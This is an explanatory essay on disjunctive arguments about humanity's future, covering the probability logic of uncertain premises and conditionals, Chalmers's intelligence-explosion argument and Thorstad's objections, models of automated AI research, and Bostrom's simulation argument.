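# Either Extinction Comes First or the Conclusion Follows: Disjunctive Arguments about Humanity's Future

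## How a disjunctive argument works and how uncertainty passes through it

Several well-known arguments about humanity's long-term future share one form. Each concludes that either humanity will probably go extinct before it reaches superintelligence (or a comparable stage of development), or a certain surprising claim is true. The best-known example is the simulation argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom presented in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). Its surprising claim is that people now alive are almost certainly living inside a computer simulation. Logicians call a claim of the form "A or B" a disjunction, and they call A and B its disjuncts. A disjunction is true if one or both of its disjuncts are true.

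Let E be the claim that humanity goes extinct before it reaches the stage in question, and let O be the surprising outcome. The bare argument then runs:

1. E or O.
2. Not E.
3. Therefore, O.

The argument is valid, which means that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The arguments are persuasive because most people want to deny E, the extinction disjunct, and optimism about human survival then leads them to O. Some arguments have more than two disjuncts. Bostrom's has a third, that advanced civilizations almost never run ancestor-simulations, which are simulations of a civilization's own past detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious. In arguments like his, O has to stand for all the disjuncts other than extinction.

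The same disjunction also supports an argument in the opposite direction:

1. E or O.
2. Not O.
3. Therefore, E.

Someone who finds O absurd but accepts the disjunction therefore has to raise their credence in extinction. (A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 for certainty that it is false to 1 for certainty that it is true.) In presenting the simulation argument, Bostrom likewise wrote that people who do not think they are in a simulation are not entitled to believe that their descendants will run lots of simulations of their forebears. Bostrom (2025) later added in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that the disjunction does not show which disjunct is true. A reader who wants to reject both E and O has to doubt the disjunction.

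### Superintelligence and the posthuman stage

The meaning of E depends on which stage extinction would prevent. Two candidates come up often and are easy to confuse.

Superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and because a single brain outdoes them at many things, such as real-time conversation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time.

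Bostrom says a civilization reaches the posthuman stage when it has most of the technology that physical law and the available matter and energy allow, including the means to turn whole planets into computers. His argument doesn't depend on when this happens, and it works as well for someone who expects it to take hundreds of thousands of years.

A civilization could have superintelligence and still be far from the posthuman stage. Genewein and colleagues warn that even AI far beyond the human level might not be able to upload human brains or build Dyson spheres, which are structures that capture much of a star's energy. Humanity could therefore go extinct between the two stages. If a superintelligence destroyed humanity before anyone had turned a planet into a computer, "extinction before superintelligence" would be false but "extinction before the posthuman stage" would be true. Being sure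 that humanity will last until superintelligence is thus not enough to deny the extinction disjunct of the simulation argument.

Humanity could also avoid extinction without ever reaching the posthuman stage. Bostrom noted that technological civilization might collapse and leave primitive societies on Earth indefinitely. An argument that has extinction as its only alternative therefore needs either a further premise that survivors eventually reach the posthuman stage or a separate disjunct for stagnation.

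### What uncertain premises guarantee

Nobody is certain of the premises of such an argument, so its validity alone does not determine how confident to be in the conclusion. Dorothy Edgington's *The Logic of Uncertainty* (1995) illustrates this with an example of the form above. A notice announces that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. A student meets Bright hurrying the other way, concludes that Dullard is lecturing, and goes to the pub. The notice may be wrong and Bright may be lying. But if the student is 99% sure of each premise, he has to be at least 98% sure of the conclusion.

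The figure comes from the Suppes-Adams theorem. The uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus its probability. Under the theorem, the uncertainty of any valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Patrick Suppes established this in 1966 and Ernest Adams built a logic on it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013). A valid argument's conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false, so the probability that the conclusion is false is no greater than the probability that at least one premise is false. That probability is no greater than the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false, because the sum counts cases where several premises are false more than once.

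In a disjunctive argument the uncertainty of "E or O" is 1 − P(E or O), and the uncertainty of "not E" is simply P(E). The theorem then gives a lower bound on the credence in O:

P(O) ≥ P(E or O) − P(E)

Someone with a credence of 0.95 in the disjunction and 0.10 in extinction must have a credence of at least 0.85 in O. If their credence in extinction is 0.90 instead, the minimum for O falls to 0.05. The bound for the reversed argument is P(E) ≥ P(E or O) − P(O). Someone who accepts the disjunction at 0.95 but dismisses O, giving it only 0.05, must therefore give extinction at least 0.90, or odds of at least nine to one.

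The credence in O equals the lower bound when E and O exclude each other. For instance, if O is the claim that humanity builds superintelligence, O is false if humanity goes extinct first. In the simulation argument, E and O can both be true, since simulated people may also die out. The credence in O can then lie anywhere from the lower bound up to the credence in the disjunction.

So far the disjunction has counted as a single premise, but in practice it is derived from several others, and their uncertainties accumulate. If five premises each have a credence of 0.9, their uncertainties add up to 0.5, so the credence in whatever follows from them must be at least 0.5. It is exactly 0.5 when no two premises are false together and the conclusion is false whenever any premise is. If the premises are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If they are either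 all true or all false, it is 0.9. All of these figures are minimums for the conclusion, which may be true for reasons that the argument does not consider.

Ten premises with a credence of 0.9 each do not guarantee the conclusion any probability above zero. The standard illustration is the lottery paradox, in which a million nearly certain premises of the form "ticket 1 will not win" lead to the false conclusion that no ticket will win. As Adams and Levine pointed out, the large number of premises is essential to such cases. But an argument about the future can leave its conclusion improbable with far fewer. Suppose that the five premises at 0.9 lead only to "E or O", and that a reader gives extinction a probability of 0.2. The guaranteed minimum for O is then 0.3, or 0.39 if the five are independent. O may therefore be less likely than not, even though every premise, including the denial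 of E, has a credence of at least 0.8.

Counting premises can also make an argument look weaker than it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a refined version of the theorem that weights each premise by how much the argument depends on it. A premise the argument could do without gets no weight, and if either of two premises would suffice without the other, each gets half weight. Suppose an argument needs one premise with probability 0.9 and at least one of two others, each with probability 0.8. Adding the premises' uncertainties allows the conclusion an uncertainty of up to 0.5, while the refined theorem lowers that limit to 0.3. It is therefore worth checking whether an argument needs all its premises, or only some of them, before multiplying their probabilities.

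### The outcome on the supposition that humanity survives

Readers of these arguments often want to know what to expect if humanity survives. This calls for a conditional probability, the probability of one claim supposing that another is true. If 70% of the balls in a bag are red, and 42% of all the balls are red with a black spot, then the probability that a randomly drawn red ball has a spot is 42 divided by 70, or 60%.

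The same division works here. Survival has the probability 1 − P(E), and survival together with O has the probability P(E or O) − P(E). So the probability of O given survival is

P(O | not E) = (P(E or O) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

If the disjunction "E or O" holds in 95 of a hundred equally likely futures, the credence in it is 0.95. If extinction comes first in 90 of the hundred, humanity survives in ten, and O is true in only five of those, so the probability of O given survival is 0.5. If extinction comes first in only 10, O is true in 85 of the remaining 90, and the probability of O given survival is about 0.94. The table keeps the credence in the disjunction at 0.95 throughout.

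| Credence in extinction first | Guaranteed minimum for O | Probability of O given survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The figures in the right-hand column fall because humanity survives in all five futures where the disjunction is false. As survival becomes rarer, those five make up a larger share of the futures in which humanity survives. An author who has shown that "E or O" is 95% likely has therefore not yet shown that survivors should expect O. The more likely a reader thinks extinction is, the further the probability of O given survival falls below 95%.

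### Two readings of "if"

Whether "if humanity does not go extinct first, then O" makes the same claim as "E or O" depends on the meaning of "if". Logic textbooks use a truth-functional "if", on which "if A, then C" is false when A is true and C is false, and true in every other case. On that reading, the conditional is equivalent to "E or O" and gets the same credence, 0.95. On the rival view, a person's credence in "if A, then C" is the conditional probability of C given A, so the conditional gets 0.5.

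The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* has an example in which the two readings give very different probabilities. Someone is 90% sure that Sue will not get a job offer and thinks it only 10% likely that she would decline one. On the truth-functional reading, this person should be 91% confident that "if they offer Sue the job, she will decline", with 90 of those 91 points coming from the cases in which Sue gets no offer. The conditional probability is 10%, which is clearly closer to what the person thinks.

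The philosopher Paul Grice defended the truth-functional reading by separating what is true from what is helpful to say. A speaker who knows that John is in the pub, and who says "he is in the pub or the library", speaks truly but misleads the listener. Grice held that odd conditionals are likewise true but misleading. The encyclopedia entry accepts his account of disjunctions but rejects it for conditionals, because the difficulty arises in belief as well as in speech. A person confident that John is in the pub can reasonably disbelieve that if he is not there, he is in the library. Grice's point about disjunctions applies here too, since someone convinced that humanity is doomed can truthfully assert "extinction or O" for any O, however absurd.

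*Probability Logic, Inferentialism, and Rationality* (Over, Gilio and colleagues, 2025) defends the conditional-probability view, partly with experimental evidence. Psychologists have told people how often C occurs with and without A, then asked how strongly they believe "if A, then C". Most people answer with the probability of C given A, regardless of whether C is more, less or equally likely without A.

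The match does not hold for conditionals such as "if Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working". A rival school, the inferentialists, takes this as evidence that A must give some support to C. Under the narrow form of inferentialism, "if A, then C" is acceptable only when C can be inferred from A but not also from not-A. Over and colleagues reply that the experiments compared sensible conditionals in which A makes a difference to C with bizarre ones in which it makes none, and left out sensible conditionals in which C holds either way. For example, a teacher can say of a brilliant student that she will pass if she revises and that she will pass if she does not, and anyone who trusts the teacher can conclude that the student will pass.

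This last pattern matters when O is a claim about the present, as in the simulation argument, because O may then be true whether or not humanity survives. The overall credence in O is an average over both cases:

P(O) = P(E) × P(O | E) + P(not E) × P(O | not E)

If the probability of extinction is 0.90 and the probability of O given survival is 0.5, survival contributes 0.05 to the probability of O, and the rest depends on how likely O is given extinction. The two schools' disagreement about what "if" means in English does not affect this arithmetic. The probability that either extinction or O occurs is 0.95, while the probability of O given survival is 0.5, and an author who writes "if we survive, then O" has to make clear which of these the argument supports.

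Over and colleagues compare a conditional to a bet that a horse will win if she runs, which is void if she doesn't run. Similarly, a bet that O is true if humanity survives would be void in 90 of the hundred futures above. It would win in five of the other ten, so fair odds would be even. A bet on "E or O" would win in 95 futures, but humanity would be extinct in 90 of those.

### Where the credence in the disjunction comes from

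The step from "E or O" to "if not E, then O" is sometimes safe. Someone who knows only that at least one of two balls is red can infer that if the first is not red, the second is. But someone who expects rain or snow tomorrow only because the forecast is for rain cannot infer that if it does not rain, it will snow. The two disjunctions can be equally probable, so the difference must lie in the grounds for them.

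Adams (1965), in *The Logic of Conditionals*, argued that the truth-functional treatment is unsafe when learning the "if" part would make a person withdraw one of the premises. A pessimist who believes "E or O" only because they believe E is in this position, since learning that humanity will survive would remove their reason for believing the disjunction. *The psychology of inferring conditionals from disjunctions* (2012) gives a compatible account. It describes the inference to the conditional as strong when the grounds for the disjunction are non-constructive, meaning that they do not depend on either disjunct alone, but says it can be very weak when the grounds are constructive.

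A good disjunctive argument therefore needs support for "E or O" that a person could keep after learning that humanity will survive. The usual support is a chain of conditional premises, each starting from the result of the one before: if humanity survives, it reaches the stage; if it reaches the stage, then O. The probabilities along the chain can be multiplied even if the premises are not independent, provided that each premise supposes everything earlier in the chain. Adams gave an example of a chain that fails this condition. It may be very likely that if Brown dies before the election, Jones will win, and very likely that if Jones wins, Brown will resign straight afterwards. It does not follow that if Brown dies before the election, he will resign after it, because the second premise assumes that Brown is alive. A premise about what advanced civilizations do can fail in the same way,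 because if only unusually cautious civilizations survive long enough to become advanced, the premise has to be true of cautious ones.

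## Good and Chalmers: superintelligence unless something prevents it

In the simplest chain of this kind, superintelligence is the outcome O. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He opened the article by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. That claim amounts to "extinction or superintelligence", but his argument for an explosion does not rely on it.

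The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) filled in the reasoning in *The Singularity*. A machine more intelligent than people will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. If people designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same. A series of ever better machines will follow only if each machine uses this ability and the improvements do not dwindle away.

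A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parallel argument that shows how much depends on the size of the improvements. If people trained a "superteacher" who was better than every existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, since training teachers is a kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers doubted that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and suspected that the limits of the brain would bring diminishing returns. Good's argument therefore needs a reason to think that machine design is different.

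### The three premises

Chalmers used "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for artificial intelligence beyond the most intelligent human. "AI++" was his term for superintelligence, which he placed at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. Absent defeaters, AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
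3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is, roughly, something that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems.

Chalmers called the first premise the equivalence premise and gave two arguments for it. One is that the brain is a machine that people will be able to emulate closely, and that an emulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so human designers should be able to produce it much faster. He later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because of a selection effect. Intelligence may have evolved on very few planets, but anyone who asks how easily it evolves must live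 on one of them, so its evolution here is weak evidence that it is easy to produce.

The second is the extension premise, which holds if people create AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible. Neither is brain emulation, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is not more intelligent. Chalmers thought programming, artificial evolution and machine learning were probably extendible. Companies use machine learning to build today's leading AI systems.

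Chalmers's third premise, amplification, comes closest to Good's argument. If the first AI+ exceeds its creator's intelligence by some amount, and each system can create a successor that exceeds it by at least the same amount, then a finite number of generations reaches AI++. Chalmers based this on a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis does not have to hold forever, and he suggested that a hundred generations might be enough. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundred generations would multiply intelligence almost 14,000 times. But if the gain started at 10% and halved with each generation, the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

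Chalmers gave a numerical credence for only one premise, that human-level AI will exist before 2100, which he put at "somewhere over one-half." He said he would be surprised to see it within three decades of writing. He claimed only a prima facie case for the steps from AI to AI+ and AI++, and he gave no probability for a defeater.

### Where extinction falls among the defeaters

Chalmers divided defeaters into situational ones, such as disasters and resource shortages, and motivational ones, in which people or machines do not want to build more intelligent systems or prevent others from building them. He distinguished both kinds from obstacles that would make a premise false.

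| What stops progress | Chalmers's category | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| War, accident or another disaster | Situational defeater | None, since the premises allow for it |
| Lack of energy, money or other resources | Situational defeater, with unclear cases | None, if it counts as a defeater |
| Unwillingness to build successors, or a ban | Motivational defeater | None, since the premises allow for it |
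| Humans are already near the upper limit of intelligence | Structural obstacle | The extension premise fails |
| Each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one | Structural obstacle | The amplification premise fails |
| Better design ability brings few other abilities | Correlation obstacle | An explosion occurs but matters less |

Extinction is one of the disasters that could prevent superintelligence. Chalmers could not exclude a global war or a nanotechnology accident that ended technological progress before AI or AI+, or a disaster caused by artificial systems. But superintelligence could also be prevented without extinction. A nuclear war could set technology back enormously and leave survivors, and a lasting ban would kill nobody. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. But when he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy,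 they agreed that the US government would not try it, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build AI+ first.

His argument thus concludes that either a defeater occurs or superintelligence arrives within a few centuries. This does not mean that extinction is the only alternative to superintelligence, because bans or lasting shortages could also prevent it. Extinction is also not always a defeater, since superintelligence would still arrive if AI+ systems outlived humanity and kept building better successors.

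Let D be the claim that a defeater prevents superintelligence within the time limit. Chalmers's premises lead directly to a conditional probability, P(O | not D). Suppose a reader gives each premise a probability of 0.9, on the supposition that the earlier steps have happened and that no defeater occurs. Then P(O | not D) is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The overall probability of superintelligence is

P(O) = P(not D) × P(O | not D)

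If P(D) is 0.3, this comes to about 0.51, and the probability of "D or O" is about 0.81. If P(D) is 0.6, the two figures are about 0.29 and 0.89. Adding defeaters to the list raises P(D), which makes the disjunction more likely to be true and superintelligence less likely.

### The charge of triviality

A claim that something will happen unless something stops it cannot be false. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, raised this kind of objection in an article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that may get in the way, and complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ and AI++.

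Chalmers defines all three terms in the 2010 article, where he notes that his conclusion would be nearly trivial if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, his word for the intelligence explosion. His definition is narrower. Suppose that people pursue AI for several centuries with ample resources, and no disaster, ban or loss of interest interrupts them, but the gains shrink and superintelligence never arrives. Chalmers's conclusion would then be false, because no defeater would have occurred.

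Shortages of resources are harder to classify. Chalmers admitted that the line between being prevented from using an ability and not having it is blurry, and that a lack of resources could fall on either side. If progress stalled because each improvement took ten times as much computing power as the one before, a defender of the argument could call this a shortage, which is a defeater and leaves the premises intact, while a critic could call it diminishing returns, which refutes the amplification premise. If the defender may choose the label after progress stalls, nothing could refute the claim, and Pigliucci's complaint is fair.

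Listing the defeaters in advance would prevent this. The list should specify, for example, how expensive computing has to become before the expense counts as a shortage. The argument also needs a time limit, or its defender can always answer that superintelligence has not arrived yet. The economist Robin Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion is too weak to matter, since rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually lead to AI++ anyway. Because Chalmers had set a limit of centuries, he could reply that a rise of three IQ points per decade gives only 90 points in 300 years, which is enough for AI+ but not for AI++.

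Finally, each item needs a probability, so that someone who disagrees can say which number is wrong. Prinz (2012), commenting on Chalmers's article, agreed that the conclusion is substantive but pointed out that the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters. He suggested that humanity might destroy itself by ordinary means such as disease or weapons. Chalmers answered that he was happy enough with the conclusion limited to "absent defeaters", but a reader who wants to know whether to expect superintelligence also needs to know how likely the defeaters are. Suppose a reader gives 0.10 to a disaster, 0.10 to a lasting shortage, 0.20 to a lasting ban and 0.05 to anything missing from the list. The probability of at least one defeater is then at most 0.45. With P(O | not D) at 0.73, the probability of superintelligence within the time limit is at least 0.40.

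### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that there is good evidence for the growth that is supposed to follow. In his view, the claim that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a long period is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed instead.

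Thorstad thinks Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is much too thin. Chalmers had argued that the computing pioneer Alan Turing had only slightly more design ability than an average person, but that the gap between what they designed was large, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, does not show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. To avoid relying on intelligence, Chalmers had restated his argument for any ability that helps to create systems with more of that same ability, such as programming. Thorstad answers that it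 is not obvious that Turing's machines had any design ability.

As positive evidence against explosive growth, Thorstad points out that good ideas usually become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip, but their research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad thinks AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

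The best reply accepts this and argues that the research workforce could grow faster than the difficulty. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out the usual model, which comes from the economics of growth. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labor. Then

rate of improvement in A = k × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much extra labor helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed human workforce, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(−β), so it falls as software improves. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling efficiency doubles the labor. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises whenever λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5 in both cases, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29% with human researchers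 and raises it by 23% with AI researchers.

Whether the real values meet this condition is an empirical question. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, express the balance as a single number, r. When r is above 1, the growth of the workforce has the larger effect and progress accelerates. They cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. But the estimates are highly uncertain and come from past research that humans led. Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example therefore applies here too, because even if r is above 1 today, we don't know how long it would stay there.

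Thorstad's other main objection is that research has bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can run faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. In AI research, the slow part might be experiments, and Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on this. If the computing power that experiments need grows in proportion to the size of the largest training runs, software improvements alone could not cause an explosion, but nobody yet knows whether it does. Training a new model can also take three months or more.

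A slow step does not stop all acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that AI capability cannot go to infinity in finite time if each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each round may bring a larger gain than the last. Chalmers needs much less than infinite growth, since his amplification premise allows decades. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold if it grew 2% a year, but only twenty if it doubled every two years. Steady doubling for two decades would be fast enough for Chalmers, so Thorstad's case against faster growth is partly irrelevant. His doubt about whether growth would last long enough still applies.

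Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in tasks related to intelligence, including the ratings of chess and Go programs. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, these ratings are logarithmic. If a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially, so the same progress can be described as linear or exponential. This weakens Thorstad's argument but doesn't help Chalmers much, because Chalmers had conceded that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

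Diminishing returns and bottlenecks make it hard to justify a credence close to 1 in the amplification premise, though they do not refute it. If a reader lowers that credence from 0.9 to 0.5 and leaves the other two premises at 0.9, the probability of superintelligence absent defeaters falls from 0.73 to 0.41.

### What AI-assisted research shows about the extension premise

Chan and colleagues collect figures on how much AI systems already contribute to AI research. At the AI company Anthropic, the share of approved code that AI wrote rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. In 2023, the best systems could finish only AI research tasks that take experts a few seconds, but they now finish tasks that take experts hours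 or days. On one AI safety problem, they found better solutions than human researchers had.

This is good evidence that machine learning is an extendible method. Chalmers mentioned that the human ability to create intelligence might run out at exactly the human level. Systems that already beat experts at some research tasks make this less plausible. They also remove one of Thorstad's doubts about the Turing example, since current AI systems clearly have some ability to design AI.

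But the extension premise is about general ability, and AI's abilities are uneven. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, even if it takes them days. Systems have improved quickly in mathematics and programming partly because they can make many attempts and immediately learn which ones worked. In biology they may have to wait for slow and costly experiments. So AI could far surpass humans in some fields long before it does in all of them, and success in programming shows little about when AI+ would follow human-level AI.

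The share of code also does not show how much faster research is going, because researchers may still have to wait for experiments and training runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the effect on speed in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their model, AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in human labor or computing power if a one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since companies launched coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own. The figure has risen recently, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also warn that AI might improve rapidly at AI research without improving as much at other economically valuable work, which is close to what Chalmers called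 a correlation obstacle.

The gap between 9% and 15% matters more for the amplification premise than for the extension premise. AI companies are still adding researchers and computers, so they could build AI+ without any self-sustaining acceleration. Chalmers allowed decades for that step. A reader who accepts the 9% figure has reason to doubt that an explosion is already under way, but little reason to doubt that AI+ would follow human-level AI in that time.

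The same evidence is little help in estimating how likely a defeater is. Cunningham and colleagues note that political and regulatory limits could slow deployment substantially even if the technical condition is met, and Chan and colleagues urge governments to develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion. A constraint that lasted for centuries would be a motivational defeater. Faster AI research might make governments more willing to impose one but leave them less time to do it.

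## The simulation argument: extinction, abstention or simulation

Like Chalmers's argument, the simulation argument starts from the survival of technological civilization, but its conclusion is about the present rather than a future event. Bostrom first estimates how many ancestor-simulations an advanced civilization could run, then works out what fraction of people would be simulated, and finally asks what any particular person should believe.

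### What a simulation of human history would cost

Simulated people matter to the argument only if they are conscious. Bostrom therefore assumes substrate-independence, the view that consciousness depends on having the right computational structure, not on what that structure is made of. He needs only a modest version of this view, on which a program would be conscious if it copied the computational processes of a human brain in enough detail, for instance synapse by synapse. A program that merely behaves like a human might not be conscious. Bostrom takes the assumption as given because many philosophers of mind accept it.

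A copied brain would need about 10¹⁴ operations per second, according to an estimate based on a piece of nervous tissue in the retina whose function engineers have already reproduced. Another estimate, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire, gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. To estimate the computing needed for the whole mental history of humankind, Bostrom multiplies a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ by 100 billion people, 50 years of life each and 30 million seconds in a year. He gives the result as 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. The correct result is about ten times that, but the error doesn't affect the argument. By one rough estimate, a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second using designs already understood. Even at the corrected upper figure of 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations, it could run more than 60,000 complete human histories every second.

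This estimate covers only the simulation of brains. Bostrom thinks the surroundings would add little computation, because they only have to be good enough that nobody inside notices anything wrong. Simulators could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail only when someone looks through a microscope. If a person noticed an anomaly, the simulators could edit that person's memory or rerun the last few seconds.

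### The fraction of people who are simulated

Let f_P be the fraction of human-level civilizations that reach the posthuman stage, and let f_I be the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations. A civilization counts as interested if at least some of its members want to run ancestor-simulations and have the resources to run many. Let N_I be the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilization runs.

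Suppose that an average of H people live in a civilization before it reaches the posthuman stage. For each original civilization there are then H unsimulated people and, on average, f_P × f_I × N_I simulations with H people in each. The fraction of people who are simulated is

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I × H) / (f_P × f_I × N_I × H + H)

Dividing the top and bottom by H gives

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

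(Using the same H throughout hides an error, which Bostrom and Kulczycki repaired in 2011 without changing the conclusion.) If the computing estimates are right, N_I is enormous. So f_sim is close to 1 unless f_P or f_I is very small, and at least one of these three claims must be true:

1. f_P is close to zero: almost no civilizations at our level reach the posthuman stage.
2. f_I is close to zero: almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
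3. f_sim is close to 1: almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated.

The disjunction depends on the assumptions about consciousness and computing power, although they are not among its disjuncts. If computers could never produce conscious people, or could never run detailed enough simulations, then f_sim would be zero however many civilizations survived and took an interest in running simulations, and all three disjuncts could be false. If a reader is 80% confident of substrate-independence and 90% confident of the computing estimates, the probability that at least one is false is at most 20% plus 10%, so the argument requires only that the reader be at least 70% confident of the disjunction.

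### How small "close to zero" has to be

Suppose each interested civilization runs a million simulations. If a tenth of civilizations reach the posthuman stage and a tenth of those are interested, there are 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 simulated histories for every original one, so f_sim is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. If only one civilization in a million reaches the posthuman stage and a tenth of those are interested, there are 0.1 simulated histories for every original one, so f_sim is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09.

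| f_P | f_I | N_I | f_sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 million | 0.9999 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1 million | 0.91 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 1 million | 0.09 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 1 trillion | 0.99999 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 million | 0.5 |

If one in ten thousand civilizations survives, a fraction most people would call close to zero, 91% of people are still simulated. "Close to zero" here has to mean small compared with 1/N_I, which is one in a million in this example. The standard becomes stricter as N_I grows. The planet-sized computer described above could run a trillion histories in about six months, and if N_I is a trillion, almost everyone is simulated even at a survival rate of one in a million. A reader who accepts the first disjunct because civilization seems fragile is therefore accepting a much stronger claim.

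The last row of the table shows that two moderately small fractions can have the same effect as one tiny one, because the formula depends on the product of f_P and f_I. If each fraction is one in a thousand and N_I is a million, half of all people are simulated, although both fractions are a thousand times larger than 1/N_I. Strictly speaking, none of the three disjuncts is then true. But if f_sim is below 0.99, the formula implies that at least one of the two fractions is below 1% when N_I is a million, and below one in 100,000 when N_I is a trillion.

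### From the fractions to our own case

Even if almost all people are simulated, it takes a further premise to conclude that a particular person probably is. Bostrom calls this premise the bland indifference principle. It applies to people who have no information about whether experiences like theirs are more likely to be simulated than other human experiences. If such a person knew that a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences were simulated, their credence in being simulated should be x:

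Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

Here Cr stands for credence and SIM for the claim that one is simulated. Bostrom gives the example of a DNA sequence that, say, 60% of people carry and that has no effect anyone could notice without a laboratory test. Someone who has not taken the test should be 60% confident of carrying it. This holds even though carriers and non-carriers lead different lives, because nothing in those lives is connected with the sequence.

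He adds a betting argument. If nearly everyone were simulated and everyone bet that they were, nearly everyone would win. He also imagines the simulated fraction rising from 98% to 99%, 99.9% and so on. At 100% a person could deduce that they were simulated, so their confidence should plausibly rise towards certainty as the fraction approaches 100%.

A common response is that the simulations may all lie in the future, which would make us part of the original history. Bostrom agrees that this is possible but thinks it improbable if simulated people will eventually be the great majority. Nobody in any of the histories can tell whether theirs is the original, and if everyone guessed that it was, nearly all of them would be wrong.

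The principle covers only which person one is. It does not imply that people should divide their credence evenly among the three disjuncts, which are rival claims about what the world is like. It is also weaker than the premise of the doomsday argument, according to which people should reason as if they were drawn at random from everyone who will ever live, even though they know which century they live in.

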